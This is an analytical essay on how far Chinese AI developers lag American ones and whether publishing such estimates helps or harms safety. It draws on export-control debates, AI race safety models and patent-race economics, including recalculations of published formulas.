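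The estimate starts from Epoch's seven-month average. ChinaTalk then considers computing power, relying on the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. The top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, IFP estimates that this should give the American developers a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates that distillation reduces that lead by 6.5 months, leaving a gap close to the one Epoch observes.

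A sixteenfold American advantage in computing power is four doublings, so a 13-month lead works out to about 3.25 months per doubling. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and covers AI risk, describes distillation as equivalent to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. That would cut the effective advantage to fourfold and the lead to 6.5 months.

ChinaTalk considers two ways of slowing down. In one, the government limits what companies can use, such as computing power or AI that automates research. ChinaTalk concludes that America would then lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it. By the rule above, halving American computing power would reduce the lead to a little over three months, and a three-quarters cut would eliminate it. The loss could be smaller in practice, because slower American progress would also give Chinese developers less to copy.

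In the other case, companies keep building but hold each new model back for longer to test it. If copying American models saves Chinese developers six months, and American companies hold their models for an extra six months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from. According to the analysis, the real gap would probably stay the same and might even widen, so America could regulate without waiting for a deal with China.

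The 6.5 months for distillation is probably the weakest number. ChinaTalk itself calls the evidence for it scarce. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, but the Hindustan Times article that cites him starts from a gap of only three to six months. The link between computing power and time is uncertain too. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with one to two years, which would make a sixteenfold advantage worth 14 to 29 months.

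ChinaTalk's headline also seems to omit its author's adjustments. The author adds two months to the American lead because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for a while. The author also suspects that following America saves Chinese companies more than 6.5 months, since they can also buy older training data cheaply and pick up research ideas. With both adjustments, China would be more than 15 months behind without America to follow. That gap would open gradually, because a lag can grow by only one month per month even if Chinese progress stops completely.

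A more serious problem is that Chinese developers may stop depending on American models. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, reportedly because copying Claude would never let it get ahead. If copying ended, China would fall further behind, but an American slowdown would no longer slow it much. Each month of American delay would shorten the lead by about a month, as Amodei assumes.

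Release delays would also distort the published lag, since Epoch dates models by public release. If American companies held every model back six more months for safety testing, Chinese models would at first appear to be about one month behind instead of seven, even though what each side could build hadn't changed. Someone who saw only the published figure might think America had lost its lead and demand that the companies hurry.

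### Keeping chips from China

Both sides of the argument over chip exports cite the gap. David Sacks, while advising President Trump on AI, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." Yet he pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's chip sales abroad, as 80,000 Hours points out. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that China is "nanoseconds behind", and wants to sell it more chips so that its developers keep using American technology.

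Anthropic cites the American lead in AI as a reason for tighter controls. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company in the Senate, said the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough to maintain and extend that lead. In a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic says the main task now is "to avoid squandering our advantage", above all in computing power.

The size of the gap doesn't show whether chip controls work, because that depends on how much the controls have widened it. China could be seven months behind whether the controls have held it back by a year or done nothing. Even a small gap might have been smaller without the controls, though many people, including Huang, took the small gap as proof that they had failed after DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025.

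Estimates of where China gets its computing power are more useful for this purpose. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites IFP's estimate that remote access supplies nearly a quarter of it and smuggled chips another fifth. If IFP's sixteenfold ratio counts both sources, China's loss of them would raise the American advantage to about 29-fold. At 3.25 months per doubling, this would eventually add a little under three months to the lead. Individual companies could be hit much harder. An analyst at Morningstar told the paper that for smaller Chinese developers, which aren't profitable and need new models to raise money, stalling is "an existential risk".

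Officials can make these decisions using private estimates, and they have intelligence reports that Epoch doesn't. They may also act without a new estimate. Tom's Hardware links the tighter chip-rental rules of late 2026 to a scandal involving Huang and a company called Megaspeed, not to any new estimate of the gap. Published estimates matter more to people who have to judge the rules from outside, such as members of Congress who hear from both Nvidia and Anthropic.

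### How long defenders have

People who defend computer systems can use the open-weight lag to estimate how much time they have to prepare. Suppose a closed American model can already break into company networks. Its developer can watch for misuse and cut off customers. Once an open-weight model can do the same, anyone can download it, and no developer will be able to intervene. As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours says people should expect whatever worries them about the best American AI today to come from China about six months later.

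The UK AI Security Institute estimated the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months. A hospital would be wise to plan for four, since preparing early costs some money but being three months late could mean a successful attack. If companies describe what a model can do before releasing it, defenders have more warning than the lag measured from the release date.

An average lag is a poor guide to when any particular capability will arrive. In July 2026, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* expected China to soon have a model on a par with Claude Mythos, whose hacking ability had alarmed the White House. It cited Z.ai co-founder Jie Tang's prediction that China would have one before the end of the year. The article treated this as a deadline for regulators in Beijing, so the Chinese government may also be able to use an estimate of the lag to prepare. Late in the year, 80,000 Hours was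 still expecting the Chinese equivalent "within months".

This decision is the strongest case for publishing a figure, because no government could privately brief every hospital, every bank and every volunteer who maintains widely used software. But defenders could get what they need from a forecast that doesn't rank any company or country, such as one that freely available models will probably be able to carry out a certain kind of attack by March. A determined reader could still work out the lag from such a forecast, but it would attract much less press attention.

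### What it is worth to know the lead

The same estimate can be valuable in private and harmful in public. For example, a developer might be deciding whether to delay a release by four months for safety work. It thinks its lead is equally likely to be two months or eight.

The payoffs are invented. Delay is worth +10 if the lead is eight months, because the developer finishes the safety work and stays ahead. It is worth −6 if the lead is two months, because a less careful rival overtakes the developer. Not delaying is worth 0 either way. Suppose also that publishing an estimate of a short lead sets off a race that lowers the developer's payoff by 8.

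| Who knows the lead | If it is 8 months | If it is 2 months | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | delay: +10 | delay: −6 | 2 |
| Only the developer | delay: +10 | no delay: 0 | 5 |
| Everyone | delay: +10 | no delay, then a race: −8 | 1 |

A developer that doesn't know the size of the gap should delay, since the average of +10 and −6 is 2. Private knowledge lets it avoid the delay that would yield −6, which raises the average to 5, so the information is worth 3. Publication gives the developer the same knowledge but adds the race, and leaves it with 1, less than the 2 it would get if nobody had measured the gap.

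If the race costs *R* instead of 8, publication is worth

½ × 10 − ½ × *R* = 5 − *R*/2

This equals 2, the value of knowing nothing, when *R* is 6. Publication is therefore better than ignorance if the loss from a race is less than 6. The break-even loss equals what the developer would lose by delaying with a short lead, because the information prevents that mistake. It stays at 6 as long as the chance of a long lead is at least three in eight. Below that, the developer wouldn't delay without information, so it has less to gain from an estimate, and the break-even loss falls. At a one-in-five chance, it is 2.5.

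The example assumes a perfect estimate, which nobody has. If the estimate identifies the right lead three times in four, private knowledge is worth 3 instead of 5, hardly better than guessing. If it is right no more than five times in eight, it adds no value, because the developer should delay regardless of the estimate.

The example also assumes that rivals stay calm when nobody publishes anything, which favours secrecy. Suppose instead that, without a published figure, rumours of a near-tie might start the same race whatever the true lead, and that a published figure would end them. Publication is then better than ignorance if the chance of rumours starting a race exceeds one in eight, and better than private knowledge if it exceeds one in two. However, the example leaves out the possibility that a rival who reads that it is eight months behind will push to catch up, which would count against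 publishing a long lead too.

So the case for publishing depends heavily on how rivals react, and the developer's need to know the figure can't justify publishing it. In this example, a company or government that only wants to make a better decision would usually prefer to keep the figure to itself.

### Where the numbers would come from otherwise

The accountability argument for publication is that without published estimates, the public would hear about rivals mainly from companies and officials with their own interests. Sacks and Huang both had interests in the question. Huang's company sells the chips. According to 80,000 Hours, the New York Times found that Sacks held stakes in 449 AI-related companies while he was shaping policy, though he says that ethics officials approved.

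The same problem arises with people who argue for caution. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic may be sincere, but it would still be awkward if the company that gains most from a slower race, or from tighter controls on its Chinese competitors, were also the main source on how far behind those competitors are.

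Something like this happened in early 2025. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he had written an essay on export controls partly because many claims made in reaction to DeepSeek were "just not correct". He said people were astonished at how cheap DeepSeek's model was and had missed a long trend of falling costs across the industry. His correction may well have been right, but it came from the head of a competing company, in an essay about restricting exports to China.

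Claims about China also help companies resist regulation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that companies such as OpenAI have opposed particular rules, including some on copyrighted material, by arguing that they would hurt America's chances in the race. If an estimate of China's lag is published, outsiders can ask how many months America is ahead and how much of that lead such a rule would take away. The estimate can't show whether China intends to race, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue depends partly on what America does.

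Even people with no obvious product to sell describe the gap very differently. At a Harvard forum in October 2026, Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, put the American lead at about six months. Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a think tank on American technological competitiveness, agreed that the United States was ahead but called the race increasingly "neck and neck", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). An audience that knew Epoch's and CAISI's figures could tell that Sullivan's number was close to the measurements and that "neck and neck" exaggerated how close the race was.

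The publishers have interests too. CAISI has orders to protect American companies from foreign regulation, and Epoch has contracts with some of the developers it measures. But they publish much of their method along with their results, so others can find mistakes. For example, Epoch's scores supported CAISI's result for V4 Pro but cast doubt on CAISI's broader claim about China. A confidential estimate gets much less of this criticism, so even a government that only wants a figure for its own use has a reason to let outsiders see at least some of the work.

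Hardly anyone has said in advance what size of lead would change their mind. Sacks's "every month counts" would sound just as urgent with a twelve-month lead as with a six-month one. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI. People can use an estimate to hold a decision-maker to account only if there is a threshold to compare it with. Anthropic hasn't said how many months count as "significant" under its policy, so no published lag can show that the company has broken its promise.

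## Models of safety when rivals learn the gap

News of a near-tie does harm only if rivals respond by taking more risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that became a journal article in 2016, is the best-known attempt to work out when they would. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that the danger increases as teams racing to build AI know more about their own and each other's capabilities.

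Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalised the model and found more support for openness. They found that it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own, unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. Part of the mathematics behind this result appears to be wrong, which matters because anyone who wants to publish AI comparisons could cite it.

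### A race in which caution costs speed

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *x*, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its performance is *x* − *s*, and the team with the best performance wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that hits everyone.

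A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − η if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, η, is how much less a team values a rival's safe win than its own. At η = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at η = 1 it regards a rival's safe win as no better than a disaster.

The number μ measures how much talent and resources matter compared with recklessness. A team that drops all its precautions gains one point of performance. If μ is 3, the strongest possible team starts three points ahead of the weakest, which is more than the weakest can make up by cutting corners. If μ is below 1, even the weakest team could win by being reckless enough.

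Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice. They do this for teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, for teams that know only their own (private information), and for teams that know everyone's (public information).

### How a lead turns into safety

Take two teams that know they are Δ apart. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the follower to overtake. If the leader chooses *s*, the follower can just beat it by choosing *s* − Δ, which would be worth *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − η)*s*. So overtaking doesn't pay as long as

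*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − η)*s*, or *s* ≤ Δ/η

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/η, where Δ is the gap, or full safety if the gap is at least η. With η = 0.9 and a gap of 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.11, so the risk of disaster is 0.89. The risk falls to 0.44 with a gap of 0.5, and to zero with a gap of 0.9 or more. The leader uses its lead to take precautions, much as Amodei wants democracies to do with their lead over China.

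A team that knows only its own capability has to guess how close its rival is. With two teams, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + η) in equilibrium, up to a maximum of 1. A strong team chooses more safety because it will probably win anyway, while a weak one takes more risk for a chance to win. If teams don't know even their own capability, they all choose the same safety level, μ/(2η), again up to 1.

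Averaging over all the capabilities the two teams might have gives the overall risk. The table uses η = 0.9.

| μ | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 1.44 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but a publisher of AI estimates can't offer it. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which route would work. Companies now test their own models constantly, so the useful comparison is between private and public information, and which is safer depends on μ.

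At μ = 3, public information doubles the risk. When information is private, the race is dangerous only if both teams are weak, since otherwise a strong and careful team wins. When information is public, the race is dangerous whenever the teams are close in capability, even if both are strong. As μ grows, the chance that both are weak falls as 1/μ², while the chance that they are close falls only as 1/μ.

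At μ = 3, openness is worse on average but much better in some races. If the teams' capabilities are 2.6 and 2.5 and each knows only its own, both choose full safety and there is no risk. If they learn that they are 0.1 apart, the risk rises to 0.89. But if their capabilities are 1.2 and 0.2, secrecy leaves a risk of 0.37, because the stronger team doesn't know how far ahead it is. Publication removes that risk.

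Lower enmity also strengthens the case for openness. With η = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 0.42 under public information and 0.56 under private information. Armstrong and colleagues noted this exception, although they state without qualification in their abstract that information increases the danger.

### Adding luck

In this model, the team with the better performance always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace that rule with a chance of winning that rises smoothly with the lead:

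*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−*md*)

Here *d* is a team's lead in performance over its rival, and *m* is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. At *m* = 0, both teams are equally likely to win, whatever the lead. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one, in which any lead guarantees a win.

Suppose two equally capable teams start with full precautions and one drops a tenth of them. Its chance of winning rises from 50 to 55 per cent if *m* is 2 and to 65 per cent if *m* is 6. If it drops all its precautions, its chance is 88 per cent if *m* is 2 and more than 99 per cent if *m* is 6.

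To find how much safety each team chooses, consider what happens if it trims its safety by a tiny amount. It loses that amount multiplied by *P*, because its AI is now more dangerous if it wins. But its chance of winning goes up by the amount multiplied by *mP*(1 − *P*), and winning instead of losing is worth *s* − (1 − η)*s*′ to it, where *s*′ is the rival's safety. In equilibrium the loss equals the gain, unless the team is already at full safety. When the teams are exactly level, *P* is one half, both choose the same safety, and the answer is

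*s* = 2/(*m*η)

Even an exact tie is therefore harmless if *m* is no more than 2/η, or about 2.2 when η is 0.9. Below 1/η, nobody cuts safety whatever the gap. Solving the same conditions for other gaps, with η = 0.9 and both teams knowing the gap, gives these risks of disaster:

| Gap | *m* = 2 | *m* = 6 | Fully decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
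| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0 |

Luck makes near-ties much less dangerous. It also makes wide gaps slightly more dangerous, because the follower always has some chance of winning and is less careful than the leader. At *m* = 6 and a gap of 0.5, the follower chooses a safety level of only 0.29 and wins 28 per cent of the time. At *m* = 2 the pattern reverses, and level teams take no risks while a team that knows it is 0.9 behind drops about a quarter of its precautions. A publisher who worries only about reporting a near-tie is assuming that the race is fairly decisive.

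### A problem with the case for openness

The main chart of Emery-Xu and colleagues compares private and public information for η = 0.9 and μ = 1.44. Private information is riskier until *m* reaches about 6, after which public information is riskier. They explain this by how quickly teams become more careful as luck matters more. Teams that know they are level see that cutting corners now gains them less, so both restore their precautions quickly. Teams that know only their own capability can't tell whether they are far ahead or hopelessly behind, so they restore theirs slowly.

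The formula for private information fails a simple test, though the explanation sounds reasonable. If the range of capabilities shrinks to zero, both teams are equally capable and both know it. Learning the rival's capability then adds nothing, so private and public information must give the same safety. At maximum enmity and *m* = 5, the rule for equally capable teams gives a safety of 2/5, or 0.40, as does the article's formula for teams that know nothing. The article's formula for private information gives (2 ln 2)/5, or about 0.28.

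The cause seems to be how the article treats luck. In the private case, the formula works as if each team knew its own luck before choosing how safe to be, while in the public case neither team knows how lucky it will be. The article therefore compares two different games, and in this test the mistake makes private information look more dangerous than it is.

One can roughly recalculate the private case directly from the payoffs by letting capability take five equally spaced values instead of a continuous range. With the chart's η and μ, the risk under private information is about 0.23 at *m* = 4 and 0.35 at *m* = 6, compared with 0.31 and 0.44 under public information. Private information is safer at both points, and the switch at 6 disappears. Five values is a coarse approximation, but that probably doesn't explain differences of eight or nine percentage points.

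There is also a smaller slip in the fully decisive case. The article says that public information is riskier than private if

μ > ((η + 1)³ + η²)/(3η)

If μ is at least η + 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of (η + 1)²/(3μ²) under private information and η/μ − η²/(3μ²) under public information. The condition for the second to exceed the first should therefore have a square where the printed one has a cube. For smaller μ, the private formula is different. When η is 0.9, the printed condition puts the break-even μ at 2.84, but the correct value is about 1.44. The chart uses that value, so its two curves should meet again at a risk of 0.49 at the fully decisive end.

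Two recalculated points are not enough to justify replacing the article's conclusion with the opposite one. In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn readers not to rely too much on any single model, including theirs. But their claim that openness is safer in moderately uncertain races should carry little weight until somebody solves the private case properly. Two other findings don't depend on that claim: luck lowers the danger of a known near-tie, and openness can be the safer policy when enmity is low.

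### How decisive and how hostile the AI race is

Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low early in a field's history, when researchers don't know which ideas will work, and high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for one ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were confident they could build one, and the United States later went ahead with the first test even though Edward Teller had worried it might ignite the atmosphere.

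AI has features of both stages. Adding computing power has improved models fairly predictably, which is why the Institute for Progress could convert computing power into months of lead. That suggests high decisiveness, at least for the next model. But the leader on Epoch's index has changed often, so being ahead on a given day has been a poor guide to who would be ahead a few months later. And if the prize is more distant, such as an AI that can do all of a company's research, it's unclear whether today's methods will produce it.

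Racers' beliefs about decisiveness matter as much as the truth, since they choose their level of safety before they know who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could raise the risk by itself. Publishers have some influence over these beliefs. An estimate of "eight months behind, with wide uncertainty about next year" gives racers less reason to hurry than a headline saying the race will soon be over.

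Enmity is easier to change than decisiveness, because it depends partly on what the loser gets. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise that the winning company will give away part of any enormous profits, which makes losing less bad compared with winning. If the winner gives away half and each company values a donated dollar at 60 per cent of one it keeps, enmity (η) falls from 0.9 to about 0.56. In a fully decisive race with a known gap of 0.5, this lowers the risk from 0.44 to 0.11.

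Bova and colleagues also find that companies would often accept a wider range of such promises once they know each other's capabilities. If so, openness could help rivals reach an agreement as well as tempt them to cut corners. The comparison between private and public information leaves out this possibility because its teams can't make agreements. Emery-Xu and colleagues list it among questions for later work.

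Hostility between governments is harder to reduce. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that autocracies care less than democracies about avoiding a disaster. In their model, a democracy chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it expects the autocracy to take less care. American officials who see China this way would have a reason to hurry even if nobody published an estimate of the gap.

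The basic version of the models may also understate the danger from losing teams, because it assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. For AI, it is more natural to assume that the loser's system can cause one too, since companies in second and third place also run and sell powerful models. Each team then bears less of the harm from its own carelessness, and Emery-Xu and colleagues calculate that the risk goes up whatever the teams know.

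### More than two racers

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses two identical players to represent the United States and China, and concedes that the real race may also include private companies and smaller states. The number of racers matters a great deal to the effect of publication. With μ = 3, η = 0.9 and a fully decisive race, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks for two and five teams:

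| Teams | Private information | Public information | Extra risk from publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.05 |

In a race between five teams, the leader expects a rival to be close behind even if it can't see which one. Publishing the gap confirms what the leader already feared, so it adds less danger than in a race between two, though a five-team race is much more dangerous to begin with. The leading American companies, which were almost level in the summer of 2026, are probably closer to the five-team case. If near-ties make companies cut safety, these companies had a reason to do so regardless of what anyone published about China.

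Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model how the number of competitors affects safety. Firms in the model divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts them towards speed and makes a disaster more likely if one of the firms builds artificial general intelligence. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value to each firm of reaching that goal turns from positive to negative, but the firms still race.

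Their work concerns the structure of the industry, and the policies they weigh include mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor. But it also suggests that published estimates could do harm regardless of how existing rivals behave. Investors who read that newcomers have nearly caught up might fund more of them. The models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu don't include investors, so they can't show whether this would happen.

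### The cases from history

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with Cold War examples. They read the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 as public news of a close race, which led President Eisenhower to speed up the American satellite programme. They attribute the American missile build-up of the same years to secrecy. Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missiles without showing them, and the US Air Force wrongly believed it was far behind.

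The missile case supports publishing accurate estimates less than it seems to, because the American build-up continued after the false belief was corrected. By 1961 the United States had learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four, but it still expanded its own force to more than a thousand by 1965. Something other than the false belief must have driven at least part of that expansion. Sputnik is an awkward example too, because the whole world watched it demonstrate what a rocket could do, and a table of benchmark scores is unlikely to have the same effect.

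### Who learns anything new

How these models apply to AI depends on what rivals would know if nobody published. In the private case, a team knows only the range of possibilities for its rival. AI developers know much more, because they can buy access to a rival's released model, or download it if it is open-weight, and test it the same day. DeepSeek, for instance, had its own estimate of V4's lag and did not need CAISI to learn roughly where the model stood.

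A report on released models mostly covers what developers have already seen. Armstrong and colleagues calculate the effect of going from no knowledge of a rival to perfect knowledge, but a report like CAISI's adds only a little to what developers know. Both the harm and the benefit of informing developers this way are therefore likely to be much smaller than the differences in the tables.

Developers do have private information about their unreleased models, so a public estimate could tell rivals something they couldn't find out for themselves. CAISI's July comparison may have done this, since it included Anthropic's Mythos Preview. If the theoretical models apply to anything in AI, they apply to cases like this, where an official tester has private information from several laboratories and must decide how much to disclose.

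Even for released models, a report from a respected tester could give rival companies a shared belief about the gap. Two companies that privately test each other's models may reach different figures, and neither can be sure what the other believes. An authoritative figure would bring them closer to the public case, in which each team knows the gap, knows that its rival knows it, and expects the rival to act on it. This effect is probably weak as long as Epoch, CAISI and the developers publish conflicting figures.

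Politicians, investors and voters learn far more from a published estimate than the teams do, because they don't run benchmarks. In the models, however, only the teams can act. Capabilities, enmity and the number of teams are all fixed before the race starts. In practice, officials can change all three by restricting chips, funding laboratories or treating a competitor as an enemy.

The leader's rule, Δ/η, gives some idea of how publishing an estimate might change the risk. With a known gap of 0.5 and η = 0.9 in a fully decisive race, the risk is 0.44. If the follower's government responds to a published figure with support that adds 0.1 to the follower's capability, the gap narrows to 0.4 and the risk rises to 0.56. If only the leader's government responds this way, the risk falls to 0.33. If both do, the gap and the risk don't change. In this model, publication does the most harm when it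 increases support for the follower more than for the leader. But the rule leaves out the time that safety research needs. If both governments spend more, dangerous systems would also arrive sooner, which is harmful even if neither side gains on the other. Models in which contestants choose how much effort to make over time handle this better.

Another difference is that the models compare policies chosen before anyone knows the gap. That suits an organisation like Epoch, which updates an index whatever the scores are, but not an official who already has a figure and is deciding whether to release it. At μ = 3, always publishing is worse on average than never publishing, but publishing a gap of 0.9 or more can only help. An official might therefore want to announce wide gaps and withhold narrow ones, but rivals would soon infer from silence that the gap was narrow.

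The models also assume that teams without information have accurate beliefs about what their rivals might be capable of. If American officials assume the worst about China whenever they lack a figure, they will behave as if the race were nearly tied even when it isn't, and secrecy will offer no protection. In the fully decisive case, a leader that is 0.5 ahead but believes it is only 0.1 ahead would choose a safety of 0.11 instead of 0.56. This assumption is the most serious weakness in using either model to argue against publication, since correcting mistaken beliefs about rivals is one of the main purposes of publication. But a careless publisher that understates the gap could reduce safety in the same way.

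Finally, each team in these models is a single decision-maker. A real company contains people who want to release a model next week and others who want another month of testing, and both groups can use a published lead. If the lead is eight months, one group can cite it as a reason to keep testing, while the other can argue that rivals are only eight months behind. Which side wins may depend on who runs the company and what it has promised. Anthropic, for example, has at least written down that a significant lead is a reason to wait.

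## Models of effort when progress is visible

In the safety models, a company that learns it is behind can drop its precautions, but it can't hire more researchers or buy more chips. Economists' models of patent races let firms change how much they spend on research. In each period, firms watch each other's progress and decide whether to speed up, slow down or quit. In AI, extra spending would bring powerful systems sooner even if nobody became less careful.

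Much of this work predicts that rivals spend most when they are close. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader makes more effort than the follower, and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro's *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987) models a two-stage race in which the leader also spends more, and both firms increase their spending if the follower catches up. A contestant too far behind to win, or too far ahead to lose, has little reason to spend more to go faster. Economists call the resulting fall in effort the discouragement effect.

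### A race to four steps

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows why even a small lead can discourage the firm that is behind. In one version of the model, two firms race to complete four steps, and the winner gets a patent. In each period, both firms choose at the same time whether to stand still, take one step or take two, and each then learns what its rival did. If both finish in the same period, the patent goes to the firm that has done more work in total, or to either with equal chance if their totals are the same.

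In an invented example, the patent is worth 100, one step costs 8, and two steps in a single period cost 20. When both firms are two steps from the patent, both take two steps at once, because a firm that took only one would lose the patent to its rival. Each pays 20 for an even chance at 100, an average gain of 30.

Suppose the leader has two steps left and the follower has four. If the follower hurries, it pays 20, but the leader takes one step in the meantime and stays ahead. The follower therefore quits, and the leader finishes at the slow, cheap pace.

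A follower that is only one step behind has a harder choice. If the leader were sure to go slowly, the follower could draw level by hurrying, which would be worth 30 for a cost of 20. But if the leader were sure to hurry, the follower would quit, and then the leader wouldn't need to hurry. So both firms have to be unpredictable. The leader goes slowly with the probability *p* that makes hurrying just break even for the follower:

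30*p* − 20 = 0, so *p* = 2/3

The follower's probability of quitting, *q*, must make the leader indifferent too. By hurrying, the leader wins for certain and gains 80. By going slowly it gains 84 if the follower quits, but only 22 if the follower draws level. So

84*q* + 22(1 − *q*) = 80, which gives *q* ≈ 0.94

The table shows average spending in one period when the leader has two steps left.

| Follower's position | Leader spends | Follower spends | Total |
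|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| One step behind | 12 | 1.3 | 13.3 |
| Two steps behind | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Spending triples when the follower draws level. A bigger prize would make firms that are level race at full speed for longer, but it wouldn't bring a follower two steps behind back into the race, because the leader can always protect its lead.

Fudenberg and colleagues also vary how often firms see each other's progress. If they see it twice as often, the follower gives up when it is half as far behind, and as observation becomes continuous, any lead is enough to make it give up. On this logic, frequent measurement would reduce racing between unequal rivals, since the leader could see the follower catching up and respond in time. AI estimates don't quite fit this pattern because outsiders usually learn how capable a model is only after its developer has finished training it,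 so a follower can make up ground before the leader notices.

### When followers can overtake

Followers stay in the race if they have some hope of leapfrogging, which is Fudenberg and colleagues' term for becoming the favourite. Leapfrogging can happen because the leader sees the followers' progress late, or because research involves luck. In another of their models, firms must make a preliminary discovery before they can develop the product. A less experienced firm may happen to make the discovery first, and the former leader may then quit.

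The leading American AI companies seem to be in a race of this kind. The lead on Epoch's index has changed hands so often that none of them has much reason to give up after falling behind. China hasn't overtaken the United States on that index, so its developers should be more likely to get discouraged. But if distillation lets them narrow the gap cheaply, they can stay in the race even with little chance of leading it.

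Discouragement also depends on the race having a finish line. *Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, 2019) cites work by Hörner on a race that never ends, in which firms try hardest when they are far ahead, to make their lead last, or well behind, to stop the rival from pulling further ahead. AI companies that keep releasing and selling new models are arguably in a race like that, in which case a wide gap might make both sides try harder.

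Laboratory evidence is also mixed. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) found that tied players made the most effort. An earlier test of Harris and Vickers's model, which has the same title as their paper, *Racing with uncertainty*, gave the model only limited support.

### News that the goal can be reached

The organiser of an innovation contest usually wants as much effort as possible for the prize money. Bimpikis and colleagues ask what such an organiser should tell contestants about each other. In their model, two contestants have to reach a milestone and then finish the project, and neither knows whether the milestone can be reached. Breakthroughs come at random, but more often to those who work harder. A contestant who has spent a year without success may therefore be unlucky, or may be attempting something impossible.

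If the organiser announces that one contestant has reached the milestone, the other learns that the goal is reachable, which is a reason to keep working (the encouragement effect). But the other also learns that a rival is ahead, which is a reason to stop (the competition effect).

Which effect wins depends partly on the size of the prize. Let *c* be the yearly cost of full effort, λ and μ the yearly rates at which a contestant reaches the milestone and then finishes, and *r* the discount rate. The leader carries on if the final prize is at least *c*/μ. The contestant left behind carries on only if it is at least

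(*c*/μ) × (1 + (2μ + *r*)/λ)

If the milestone takes a year on average, finishing takes two more years and *r* is 10 per cent, the leader needs a prize worth two years of costs to stay in the race, and the laggard needs one worth 4.2 years of costs. Unlike in the four-step race, a large enough prize keeps the laggard in, because the leader can always lose its lead through bad luck. People who expect advanced AI to bring enormous wealth or military power will probably think the prize is far above both thresholds.

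A public leaderboard also makes contestants more pessimistic when nobody succeeds. Suppose two contestants each start with a 50 per cent belief that the milestone is reachable and expect that, if it is, each would take a year on average to reach it. After a year without success, a contestant who sees only its own failure puts the chance at about 27 per cent, while one who can see that its rival has failed too puts it at about 12 per cent.

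Among the policies that Bimpikis and colleagues compare, the best for the organiser is usually a silent period, in which the organiser says nothing about progress until a fixed date and then announces whatever has happened. Contestants don't lose heart as quickly, and a success still becomes known in time to encourage the others. The Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations, had a live leaderboard, but most teams posted their progress only shortly before the yearly deadline, so the effect was much like that of a silent period.

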